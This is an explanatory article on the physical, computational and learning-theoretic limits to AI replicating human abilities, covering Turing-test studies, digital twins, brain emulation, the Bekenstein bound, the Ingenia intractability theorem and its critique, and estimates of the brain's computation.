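# Physical and economic limits on how closely AI systems can replicate human capabilities

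## What it means to replicate a human capability, and what could limit it

The physical and economic limits on artificial intelligence are those that computation, energy, data and cost place on how closely AI systems can match what people do. The leading systems of 2026 are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train them further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Building and running these models takes specialised chips, electricity, human writing to learn from, and money. All of these are finite, and researchers disagree about which of them, if any, will keep AI systems from matching human ability.

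Doubts that machines can replicate human capabilities are older than electronic computers. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, could do only what people knew how to order it to perform. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) sorts her remark and the many later arguments like it by the obstacle each alleges. Some sceptics hold that no computer could produce human-level language, others that computing it would take impossibly long, and others that no feasible amount of data would be enough to learn it. The word "replicate" covers several different aims, so it helps to settle its meaning before weighing these claims.

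### Four targets

Anna is a tax adviser who prepares returns and answers clients' questions. An AI system might replicate her capabilities in any of four senses. It might do her work as well as she does. It might chat with clients well enough that they cannot tell it from a human adviser. It might predict what Anna in particular would say about a borderline deduction. Or it might copy how her brain works.

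A system needs to resemble Anna least when it only has to do her work, because a tax return can be correct however the system produced it. People have to be autonomous, work in real time and handle whatever situations arise. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) points out that an engineer can usually design a machine for a given task without meeting those demands. A tax program, for example, can take all night to complete one return and doesn't need any knowledge of cooking.

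There is good evidence that passing for human is a different skill from doing a human's job well. In the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950 as the imitation game, an interrogator exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and then says which is the person. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran the game with a five-minute limit. When they instructed the model GPT-4.5 to play an introverted young person who uses slang, interrogators picked it over the real human in 73% of games. Without that persona, the same model, with the same knowledge, won 36%. GPT-4o, also without a persona, won 21%, no better than ELIZA, a rule-following chatbot from the 1960s, which won 23%. Interrogators were most often right when they judged a witness to be human because it did *not* know something. An AI adviser that can recite the whole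 tax code might therefore do the job better than a human adviser but reveal that it is a machine by knowing so much. Bergen concludes in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness.

Predicting Anna means matching her answers, including her quirks and mistakes. Researchers call a model of one individual a digital twin. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a language model each participant's answers to more than 500 questions, then put new questions to both the person and the twin across 19 studies. The twins scored 0.748 on a scale where 1 is perfect accuracy, but random answers scored 0.629, and the same model with no information about the person scored 0.734. Most of the twins' score came from knowing what people in general say. The correlation between the twins' answers and the participants'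 answers, which does reflect differences between individuals, averaged only 0.20. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) makes the same point about personality questionnaires, where a low average error is not in itself evidence that a model has captured a particular person.

People's inconsistency also sets a rough cap, the human consistency ceiling, on how well any model can be shown to predict them. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) asked about a thousand Americans the same survey questions twice, two weeks apart, and people agreed with their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time. Records of a person are also always incomplete, so every twin is what *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) calls a lossy representation.

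Copying the mechanism is the most demanding aim. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) distinguish a simulation, which matches a system's outputs, from an emulation, which produces those outputs through the same internal causes at a chosen level of biological detail. They give the example of a language model that learns from someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, the model would probably invent a plausible one, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would find the memory or report that there was none. *A theory of neural emulators* (2024) draws on the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels: the function a system computes, the procedure it follows, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. For Anna, these would be the tax due, her way of working it out, and her neurons. A tax program needs to match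 only the function. Present AI systems do not try to replicate the neurons, and their architectures are fundamentally different from brains, according to State of Brain Emulation Report's *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025).

The four aims face different obstacles. Recording every neuron in a living human brain may prove unworkable, which would prevent copying Anna's brain but not filling in her clients' returns. Anna's inconsistency limits how well a model can predict her, but a more consistent program may give better advice than she does. If finding the cheapest lawful structure for a large corporate group took more computation than anyone could ever supply, no machine would find it, but imitating Anna would be no harder because she doesn't find it either.

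Where these aims depend on one another, the dependence is mostly in one direction. A faithful emulation of Anna's brain would also do her work and pass for human in conversation, so a proof that no machine can do her work would rule out the emulation too. The other aims might still be achievable even if it were proved that nobody can scan her brain.

### Three kinds of limit

A *principled limit* follows from mathematics or physical law and holds for every possible method. For example, Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. A physical example is the Landauer limit, the minimum energy any device needs to erase one bit of information at a given temperature.

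A *contingent limit* comes from present technology, supply or prices, and can change. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that reconstructing one neuron with its connections cost about $16,500 in the first complete map of a nervous system, that of a roundworm, and costs roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 each, reconstructing the 86 billion or so neurons of a human brain would still cost about $8.6 trillion, which is prohibitive today, though no physical law keeps the price that high.

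A *method-relative limit* applies to one way of building AI but not to all. The single-layer perceptron, an early neural network, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and answers yes if the sum exceeds a threshold *t*. For example, its two inputs could represent whether each spouse claims a tax credit that the couple receives only if exactly one of them claims it. Each input is 1 if that spouse claims the credit and 0 otherwise, and the weights are *a* and *b*.

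- Neither claims, and the answer must be no: 0 is not above *t*.
- One claims, and the answer must be yes: *a* is above *t*, and so is *b*.
- Both claim, and the answer must be no: *a* + *b* is not above *t*.

These requirements contradict one another, because if two numbers each exceed a threshold of zero or more, their sum must exceed it too. No weights will work, however much data or computation is used. A network with one more layer can implement the rule easily.

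Training data can impose limits of this kind too. Guerzhoy's earlier *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024; AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) observes that a learning problem may become easier when the data include the intermediate steps. For example, learning from only the final figure on each tax return may be harder than learning from the worksheets as well.

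Current shortcomings and fundamental limits are easy to confuse. In a 2020 paper that Guerzhoy examines, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller took the failure of the model GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals" as a sign that such problems lay beyond any model that learns from text alone. GPT-3, a larger model of the same type, soon managed them. Guerzhoy finds a class of arguments that sound like reports of current shortcomings but would, if correct, establish fundamental limits that nobody has yet shown to hold.

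### Units and methods of estimation

A few units recur throughout the subject.

| Unit | What it measures | For scale |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP | One arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part | 2.5 × 1.2 takes one |
| FLOP/s | Such operations per second | Simulating a mouse brain with simplified neurons takes about 10¹⁴, by the estimate of Zanichelli and colleagues |
| Joule | Energy | Lifting an apple by one metre takes about one |
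| Watt | Power, in joules per second | A human brain runs on about 20 |
| Token | A piece of text that a language model reads or writes | A short word, or part of a long one |
| Order of magnitude | A factor of ten | From 10 to 1,000 is two |

*Training compute* is the number of operations used to make a model, and *inference compute* is the number used each time the model is used. They are roughly comparable to Anna's education and her hours with clients, except that every new adviser has to go through school, while a developer trains a model once and copies it.

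Estimates of a limit come from four kinds of reasoning. Bounds derived from physics are the most reliable, but they are often loose. Today's chips, for example, use far more energy than the Landauer limit requires.

The brain can also serve as a benchmark. One multiplies its number of neurons by the operations per second assigned to each. Zanichelli and colleagues put a mouse neuron at between 0.3 and 4 million FLOP/s, in models that treat it either as a single point or as five compartments. The total is an estimate of how much computation would suffice if the model includes the right details, but a more efficient program might need much less. Estimates for the human brain also differ by several orders of magnitude.

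Extrapolating a trend is quicker and riskier. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the data rate of neural recordings rose about a hundredfold between 2008 and 2025. Researchers can now record roughly a million neurons in a mouse, around 1% of its brain. If the data rate rose another hundredfold at the same pace, and all of that growth went into recording more neurons, recordings would cover the whole mouse brain in about 2042. But Zanichelli and colleagues expect such recordings of mammals to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future, because of physical constraints that the extrapolation leaves out.

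The last approach compares costs. Say Anna charges $200 for a tax return and a system drafts one for $5 of computing. If she spends $50 worth of time checking each draft and redoes one in twenty from scratch at another $200, the average return costs $65. Computing accounts for less than a tenth of that, so cheaper chips would barely change the comparison.

### The argument from the brain's existence

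One argument bears on every claim that human ability is physically out of reach. It has three premises.

1. Anna's abilities come from physical processes, chiefly in her brain.
2. Her brain runs on about 20 watts and reached adult competence on some two decades of experience.
3. Physical law permits whatever a physical system actually does.

So no physical law rules out a system with Anna's abilities on that budget. The energy part of the budget, 20 watts for 20 years, is only about 3,500 kilowatt-hours, roughly the electricity an American home uses in four months.

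The third premise is hard to dispute. The second needs a qualification, because it counts Anna's two decades of experience but leaves out the extensive structure that evolution had already given her brain. Most of the philosophical disagreement concerns the first premise and what follows from it. Someone who thinks the mind is not physical will reject that premise. Guerzhoy describes the physicist Roger Penrose's subtler view that human thought may be a computational process of some sort, but not one that an ordinary computer can carry out. If Penrose is right, the conclusion still holds, because a brain is a physical system, but it would not help anyone trying to replicate human thought on chips.

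Guerzhoy extends the argument to evolution. Suppose that producing creatures with human-level language is computationally intractable, meaning that the work required grows explosively with the size of the problem. Since physical processes on Earth produced such creatures, either an exponentially unlikely event happened here or P ≠ NP is false. P ≠ NP, the standard assumption behind claims of intractability, is that some problems with quickly checkable answers have no quick solution. Guerzhoy finds it easier to believe that this assumption is false. But the reasoning has a gap, because intractability describes how the work grows as problems get larger, and the problem solved on Earth had one particular size, with a whole planet and billions of years available to solve it.

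*Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) reaches the opposite conclusion. It asserts that systems which behave like humans under all circumstances are computationally intractable, because no efficient algorithm solves every instance of the problem. But Anna's brain doesn't solve every instance either, so a machine that replicates her doesn't need to.

The argument leaves nearly all the practical questions open. It does not establish that silicon chips can do what neurons do. *A theory of neural emulators* maintains that nothing in physics prohibits a complete emulation, but this is a considered opinion, not a proof, and Zanichelli and colleagues list as unresolved which biological details a faithful copy would need. Anna learned by living among people and making mistakes that mattered, so her example does not guarantee that a system can match her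 by learning from text. A machine equal to Anna might also be possible and still cost more than she does. Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* reports that scientists now expect human brain emulation to happen eventually, though probably not for a few decades. That is a forecast from people close to the work, and the existence of brains lends it only modest support.

### AI systems in late 2026

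AI systems match people most closely in short conversations. In Jones and Bergen's longer games, which lasted 15 minutes, interrogators took GPT-5 with a persona for the human 59% of the time. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected Finnish judges to do better, since models see comparatively little Finnish in training. But over games of 30 to 100 minutes, 17 judges identified ChatGPT 5.2 correctly, 16 chose wrongly and 3 were undecided. Thirty-six games are too few to rule out a modest ability to tell the difference. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) ran 37 games without a time limit, and only one participant mistook the machine for the person, but they used GPT-4-Turbo, a much older model. AI systems have become better at predicting individuals, though their predictions remain incomplete. In Park and colleagues' latest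 results, Claude Opus 5.5, given a two-hour interview and survey answers, matched 72.8% of people's responses, about seven points short of people's own consistency. The extra information did not help it predict their choices in games played for real money. Copying the mechanism has barely begun for humans. As of September 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest piece of human brain mapped at the level of individual connections was about one cubic millimetre. As for doing the work itself, Bergen remarks that AI can already answer many questions faster and more accurately than people can. Answering a question is a short task, though. Performance on longer tasks is measured separately by the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate.

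## Whether imitating humans is impossible in principle

Some sceptics claim that no machine could imitate a person, however much hardware and data its builders had. That could be true if a person's behaviour has no finite description, if the only description is too large to store, or if a compact description exists but is too hard to find. Most of the current dispute concerns the last possibility, particularly a 2024 theorem about learning from examples.

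### How much information a brain can hold

In 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein argued that a region of limited size and energy can hold only a limited amount of information. If an object fits inside a sphere of radius *R* and has total energy *E*, the number of bits *I* that a complete description of it takes satisfies

*I* ≤ 2π*RE* / (*ħc* ln 2)

where *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant and *c* is the speed of light. Bekenstein reached the formula by imagining what would happen if someone dropped the object into a black hole. If the object held more information than this, the total entropy of the universe would fall, which the laws of thermodynamics forbid.

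The energy *E* includes the object's mass-energy, *mc*². With the constants filled in, the limit is about 2.6 × 10⁴³ bits times the mass in kilograms times the radius in metres. A human brain has a mass of about 1.5 kilograms and the volume of a sphere 6.7 centimetres in radius, so its Bekenstein bound is 2.6 × 10⁴³ × 1.5 × 0.067, or about 2.6 × 10⁴² bits.

Imitation seems unlikely to need anything close to this. Only black holes reach the bound, and a brain could release most of the energy in the formula only by being annihilated. Rough calculations for Anna, the tax adviser, illustrate the gap.

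| What one describes | Approximate bits |
|---|---|
| Every word Anna speaks in 80 years, at 16,000 words a day and one bit per character | 3 × 10⁹ |
| The strength of every synapse in her brain, for 10¹⁵ synapses at five bits each | 5 × 10¹⁵ |
| The exact microscopic state of 1.5 kilograms of water at body temperature | 6 × 10²⁶ |
| The Bekenstein bound for a brain | 3 × 10⁴² |

Neuroscientists generally think that people store much of what they have learned in the strengths of their synapses, the connections through which neurons signal. If these strengths hold most of what matters about Anna, her description would fit on a few dozen large hard drives. Other details of her cells may matter too, but even a record of every molecule would contain about 15 orders of magnitude less information than the bound allows.

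If Anna's brain has finitely many distinguishable states, as the bound implies, and receives finitely many distinguishable inputs in her lifetime, then a finite list could give her response to each, with probabilities where the response is partly random. A computer can follow any finite list. Turing's proof that some problems are uncomputable doesn't rule this out, because it concerns rules that must be right about infinitely many cases. If Penrose is correct that human thought is not an ordinary computation, then no neat general rule generates Anna's answers, but some program would still produce them, even if it were extremely long.

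Noise and chaos rule out one kind of imitation: no machine could reliably predict the exact words a particular person will use next Tuesday. Synapses often fail to pass on signals they receive, partly by chance. In a chaotic system, small differences also grow exponentially. If differences in the person's brain doubled every tenth of a second, measuring it a thousand times more precisely would extend an exact forecast by only one second, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand.

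But Anna is subject to the same noise. If she were returned to the same state, as closely as physics permits, she would not always say the same thing, just as survey respondents do not always repeat their earlier answers. A reasonable target for an imitation is therefore to match her probability of giving each reply. A simulated die is a good imitation of a real one if each face comes up a sixth of the time, even though the two dice usually show different numbers.

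### Why a machine cannot store every reply

The simplest description of someone's conversation would be a table of replies. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that uses such a table. Its programmers write down every sensible typed conversation that fits into an hour. Whenever the interrogator types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way as the current one and prints its next line. The machine would pass the Turing test, yet Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster. He concluded that intelligence depends on how a system arrives at its replies as well as on what they are.

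The table would need far more entries than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Two people who talk for five minutes at 180 words a minute produce 900 words, or about 4,500 characters. In 1951 the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that English carries roughly one bit of information per character, since context makes most letters easy to guess. On average, then, each further character doubles the number of plausible conversations, so 4,500 characters give 2⁴⁵⁰⁰ of them, or about 10¹³⁵⁰. Block's machine needs fewer entries because it stores only one reply to each thing the interrogator might say. If the interrogator supplies half the characters, the table has 2²²⁵⁰ entries, or about 10⁶⁷⁷.

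In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber used this explosion to argue against Block. In an interactive proof, a questioner who picks questions unpredictably can become almost certain that the other party has some ability, because a party without it would very probably fail to answer correctly. A machine with a small part of Block's table would fail in this way, since the interrogator would soon type something that the table lacks. A machine with the whole table could not exist. The physicist Seth Lloyd has estimated that the observable universe can hold at most about 10¹²⁰ bits. Even at one bit per entry, that would cover only 400 characters from the interrogator, or less than a minute of conversation at the pace above.

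Shieber's *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) strengthens the argument by accounting for the time needed to fetch a reply. If the machine must answer within ten seconds, the whole table has to lie within five light-seconds, because the signal must travel out and back no faster than light. A sphere of that radius can hold at most about 4 × 10⁸⁸ bits, so the table could cover a conversation of at most about 40 seconds. A store that dense would also be a black hole, and no reply could escape from it.

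Block had anticipated that his table would be impossibly big. He was making a point about the concept of intelligence, and he thought it was enough that the machine is conceivable. Shieber replies that a test doesn't become invalid because something that cannot exist would pass it. The question of imitation doesn't depend on who is right. A model with a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, occupies about 1.6 × 10¹³ bits if each parameter takes 16, which is negligible compared with 10⁶⁷⁷. A language model that passes a five-minute Turing test must therefore answer remarks that nobody has made before by using regularities that take up far less space than the replies themselves. These regularities need not be deep, since even ELIZA's short set of rules fooled some interrogators.

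### The Ingenia theorem

Even if a compact program that imitates people exists, it may be too hard to find. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove that building human-like AI by learning from human behaviour is intractable. They conclude from this that the systems developers produce in the next few decades can only be "decoys".

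Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size *n*, such as *n*³. For *n* = 100, *n*³ is a million, while the exponential 2*ⁿ* is about 10³⁰. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would provide fast methods for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose answers can be checked quickly. If P ≠ NP, some problems in NP have no fast method, so no NP-hard problem has one either.

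The paper's central character is a fictional engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who faces a problem that van Rooij and colleagues call AI-by-Learning. The engineer receives a size limit *K* and can draw as many examples as needed from a distribution *D*, each consisting of a situation *s* and a behaviour *b*. The task is to find a program no longer than *K* for an algorithm *A* that, with probability at least δ(*n*), satisfies

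Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

In this formula, *n* is the length of a situation written as zeros and ones, *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ is the set of behaviours a person might show in situation *s*. For example, *s* might be a client's question and the relevant facts about the client. If there are 1,000 possible answers and a human adviser might give any of 10 of them, a program that answers at random is right 1% of the time.

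The engineer only has to beat that 1% by ε(*n*), and only has to succeed with probability δ(*n*). Both numbers can be tiny as long as they shrink no faster than some fixed power of 1/*n*. With *n* = 1,000, one in a million could be enough. The other conditions also favor the engineer. The data contain no errors or bias, and the engineer may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that human cognition is a kind of computation, so a suitable algorithm exists. They also allow that it may run quickly, so any difficulty must come from finding it.

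To show that the task is nevertheless intractable, they relate it to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Here one can draw strings of *n* zeros and ones, each with a label that is either 0 or 1, and one has a size limit *k*. One also knows that exactly one of these statements is true:

- Some fast program no longer than *k* predicts the label correctly every time.
- No program that short, however slow, is right with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(*n*^(1−γ)), where γ is a constant between 0 and 1.

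A theorem from Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, implies that determining which statement is true is NP-hard, even though the cases are far apart. With *n* = 10,000 and γ = 1/2, the second statement allows an advantage over coin-tossing of only about 10⁻³⁰.

The proof then runs as follows.

1. Suppose that some fast learning method *M* solves AI-by-Learning.
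2. Take any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat each string as a situation and its label as the only human-like behaviour, and set *K* equal to *k*. Guessing is now right half the time.
3. Run *M* on examples from this instance. It returns an algorithm *A*.
4. Test *A* on new examples and count how often it is right.
5. Repeat the last two steps many times and keep the best algorithm. The repetition is necessary because *M* may succeed only occasionally. If it succeeds once in 100 runs, the chance that 1,000 runs all fail is about 1 in 20,000.
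6. If the best algorithm clearly beats guessing, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise answer that none does.

If a perfect program exists, *M* will almost certainly find something better than guessing in one of its runs. If none exists, no algorithm within the size limit can beat guessing by enough to show up in the tests. The procedure is therefore fast and almost always right. But Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard, so a fast procedure for it would give fast randomised methods for every problem in NP. *M* therefore cannot exist if there are no such methods, an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. Van Rooij and colleagues call this result the Ingenia theorem.

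Van Rooij and colleagues argue that the theorem covers individual capacities such as language, reasoning and perception as well as the whole mind, because each of these can deal with an unlimited range of situations. They also argue that building the mind piece by piece would not help, because if engineers could make the pieces and put them together quickly, they would have a fast way to make the whole. They attribute the apparent success of existing systems to undemanding tests, and say that however much AI improves, it will remain "wrong in exponentially many situations".

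A system can err on exponentially many inputs and still err rarely. There are 2*ⁿ* binary strings of length *n*, so a system that errs on only one in a billion still errs on exponentially many. For *n* = 100, that is about 10²¹ strings, and a user might never encounter one of them.

The hard cases behind the theorem are also peculiar. When a perfect program exists in Hirahara's construction, it computes a linear rule, meaning it checks whether an odd number of certain positions in the string contain a 1. Hirahara points out that Gaussian elimination, a standard method for solving simultaneous equations, easily finds a rule that fits the data. The NP-hard part is deciding whether a sufficiently short program can express the rule. Any linear rule takes only about *n* bits to write down, one for each position. An engineer with slightly more memory than a single situation takes up could therefore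 predict the labels in these cases perfectly. Actual AI models have vastly more memory than that.

A defender of the theorem could turn to cryptography instead. Hirahara notes that Leslie Valiant, the founder of the mathematical theory of learning, observed in 1984 that cryptographic assumptions imply some rules are unlearnable even without a tight size limit. A good cipher, for example, is quick to run, but examples of its output do not reveal how to predict more of it. Unlearnable distributions therefore very probably exist, but this does not show whether human behaviour is one of them.

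### Does the proof apply to human behaviour?

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Michael Guerzhoy argues that van Rooij and colleagues conflate these questions by using *D* in two senses. When they introduce AI-by-Learning, *D* stands for the situations people meet and what they do in them. In the proof, it stands for any distribution from which a program can quickly draw examples. The second step above needs the broader meaning because it feeds Hirahara's artificial strings to the learning method. A method that is excellent at learning how tax advisers answer questions might fail completely on those strings. It then could not be used to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and there would be no contradiction.

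Guerzhoy illustrates the flaw with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The proof uses no facts about people, so one can replace human behaviour with ImageNet's photographs and labels without changing the mathematics. The proof would then show that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, yet neural networks learned to do it in 2012. Guerzhoy adds a simpler example in case someone objects that the networks somehow succeeded at an intractable task. The same argument would imply that it is intractable to learn to tell whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is obviously false.

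Intractability results usually concern the worst case. Satisfiability, or SAT, is the problem of deciding whether variables can be set to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. It is NP-hard in general. But if each condition mentions only two variables, a computer can solve the problem quickly, because setting one variable forces the value of another and the computer can follow the chain. So a puzzle can be an instance of SAT without being hard. In the same way, a proof that some distributions are unlearnable leaves open whether the human distribution is one of them.

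This also undermines the claim that Dr. Ingenia's task is easier than any real engineer's. Clean data and a low standard of success make it easier, but it is harder in that Dr. Ingenia needs a method that works for every distribution, not just for human behavior. Guerzhoy concludes that the theorem gives no lower bound on the difficulty of the real task.

Some evidence suggests that human behaviour is not a worst case. Language models predict the next word of unfamiliar human writing far better than chance, the sort of modest success that the theorem is supposed to rule out. Children also learn to behave like people, although evolution gave them a head start. Neither fact shows that machines can learn all of human behaviour, and van Rooij and colleagues would object that next-word prediction covers a narrow range of situations.

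Van Rooij has emphasised that the proof does restrict *D* to distributions from which a fast program can draw examples. That is a natural restriction if human thought is itself a fast computation. Guerzhoy answers that it is much too weak, because it admits distributions full of ungrammatical strings that no one would produce, and others that a cryptographic function generates.

Van Rooij and Olivia Guest treat the theorem as established in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, a June 2026 article in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*. They write that the sun will die out before machine learning produces AGI, and do not discuss Guerzhoy's objection. In a footnote to the preprint, though, they accept that AI systems may predict or mimic people on "well-circumscribed tasks", and say that the theorem only rules out doing so across all domains.

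This concession is significant because preparing a tax return is arguably a well-circumscribed task, so the theorem would not rule out a machine doing much of Anna's work. The concession is also hard to reconcile with the mathematics, because the formal problem contains no condition about the breadth of the domain. If the proof applied to human behaviour in general, it would also apply to behaviour on tax questions, for the same reason that it would apply to ImageNet.

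### What a repaired proof would need

Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that human-like AI is learnable, and he thinks someone could at least attempt a better proof. Such a proof would first need a mathematical description of human behaviour, and at present nobody can state precisely which distribution over situations and responses counts as human. It might be enough to show that human behaviour is "almost" arbitrary, meaning that it contains nearly every pattern a fast program could generate. Guerzhoy says this result would be very interesting, but the known structure of human behaviour counts against it. For example, human chess players' moves almost always obey the rules.

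Another approach is to look for some part of human behaviour that is provably unlearnable. People can follow algorithms, including cryptographic ones. Suppose Anna encrypts her notes with a one-time pad, which combines each letter with a secret random one. No learner could predict the encrypted text without the pad, but neither could another person, because both lack the necessary information. Guerzhoy therefore asks for an unlearnable part that is interesting in its own right.

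It is hard to find a human ability that an AI system could not, in principle, learn from data people produce. People have limited working memory, so they usually carry out long procedures on paper, and their worksheets may end up in the training data. The procedures themselves are often public. For example, a patient person can compute a cryptographic hash, a fixed-length code derived from a message, by hand. Nobody could work out the rule from pairs of messages and hashes, but a system trained on textbooks and computer code can learn it from a written description.

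A repaired proof would also have to account for inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to favour some patterns over others. The "no free lunch" theorems show that no method is better than the rest on average across all possible problems, but some methods are much better on particular problems. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter to every part of an image, learn quickly from photographs because an edge or an eye looks much the same wherever it appears. Some other bias may suit human behaviour as well as this one suits photographs. Researchers may never find it, but Guerzhoy knows of no proof that they can't.

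Recent work in complexity theory does not fill these gaps. Even if P ≠ NP, hard cases of NP problems might be so rare that they hardly ever come up, and researchers are still trying to establish how worst-case hardness relates to average-case hardness. *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland* (Hirahara and Nanashima) shows that NP is hard on average exactly when it is hard on average to estimate the length of the shortest program that fits a set of data, where there may be no program that fits perfectly. *Non-Levin NP-Hardness of Implicit MCSP and PAC Learning under Few Assumptions* (Goldberg, Juvekar and Kabanets, 2026) derives new hardness results by assuming that a strong method of scrambling programs exists and that certain efficient systems of logical proof do not. These results are about abstract families of problems, and someone would still have to connect them to the data that people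 generate.

Even if the proof were repaired, it would establish only a method-relative limit. The engineer in AI-by-Learning sees only what people do in various situations, and the proof would show that this is not enough. It would not rule out copying a brain from a scan, which contains information that recorded behaviour leaves out.

### Why so many objections are about learning

Unlike most sceptical arguments, the Ingenia theorem is precise enough to check. In his 2026 taxonomy, Guerzhoy tries to state other such arguments in the same language and sorts them into five groups.

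| Obstacle | Claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computability | No computer can produce human-level language | Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorems about the limits of formal proof |
| Complexity | Producing it would take impossibly long | The philosopher Jerry Fodor's argument that thinking requires solving the frame problem, working out what an action leaves unchanged |
| Learnability | No feasible amount of data is enough to learn it | The Ingenia theorem |
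| Representation | Language models cannot encode the necessary procedure | The comparison of language models to "stochastic parrots" that stitch together familiar phrases |
| Category error | Producing it is not a computation at all | One reading of Noam Chomsky's claim that true intelligence is capable of moral thinking |

Guerzhoy finds that surprisingly many of these arguments are about learnability, including some that sound like claims about what a model could ever represent. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, for instance, argues that human-level intelligence needs a world model, an internal representation of how the world works, and that language models have none. But mathematicians have shown that sufficiently large neural networks can approximate a very wide range of functions. A large network could therefore contain a world model, so LeCun has to show that training on text would not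 produce one. Guerzhoy gives the same reading of the computer scientist Judea Pearl's argument about reasoning over interventions, such as what would happen if a doctor changed a treatment. Chomsky's point that children acquire language from very little data may also be a learnability argument.

The finding depends partly on how Guerzhoy classifies the arguments. When someone says that language models lack a particular mechanism, he treats this as a claim about learning unless there is reason to do otherwise. A different rule would classify more arguments as claims about representation, and he admits that several can be read in more than one way. His rule is sensible for large networks, though, because it is much easier to show that present models lack a mechanism than to show that no setting of their parameters could contain it.

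Classifying the arguments this way changes what counts as evidence about them. No experiment could show that language is not a computation, but researchers can gather evidence on whether learning human-level language would take too much data. They can measure how quickly models improve as data and computation increase, and compare what the models would need with what is available.

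## How much computation a human brain performs

The human brain is the only system known to do everything that people can do, so researchers have used it to estimate how much computation human abilities require. The most thorough attempt is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimation.

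Because neurons do not do floating-point arithmetic, Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to perform any cognitive task a brain can, given the right software and enough memory. He thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. These are the personal probabilities of someone trained in philosophy, and he warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may lean towards low figures.

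### Counting signals between neurons

A neuron communicates mainly by firing, which sends a brief electrical pulse called a spike down a long fibre to its synapses. When a spike arrives, a synapse can release chemicals that slightly raise or lower the next neuron's voltage. If that voltage passes a threshold, the next neuron fires too. Carlsmith's "mechanistic method" counts how often spikes reach synapses and assigns a number of arithmetic operations to each arrival.

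| Quantity | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10¹¹ | 10¹¹ |
| Synapses per neuron | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Synapses in the brain | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes reaching each synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| Spikes reaching all synapses per second | 10¹³ | 10¹⁵ |
| FLOP for each arrival | 1 | 100 |
| FLOP/s for the brain | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |

Several older estimates assumed that neurons fire about 100 times a second. Carlsmith's rate is much lower because spikes use a lot of energy. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of only 1.8 spikes per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. If Lennie was wrong and the average is closer to 10 spikes per second, the top of Carlsmith's range rises to 10¹⁸.

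The low figure of one FLOP covers a single addition of the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage. The high figure allows for the rise and fall of a spike's effect over about 20 milliseconds, which the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar estimated at 40 FLOP, and leaves a margin for processes that nobody understands yet. Carlsmith thinks 100 FLOP would probably cover learning as well. The usual training method for artificial networks works backwards through the network to adjust each connection, which takes about as much computation as running the network forwards.

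A computer also has to work out when each neuron fires. The brain has thousands of times more synapses than neurons, but a simulation may recalculate each neuron's state a thousand times a second, whether or not a spike has arrived. A simple model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich needs 13 FLOP per neuron per millisecond, or about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the whole brain. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe how charged particles flow through a neuron's membrane, need about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith expects many computational neuroscientists to consider these equations more detailed than the task requires, so he keeps 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s as his range for the brain's total computation.

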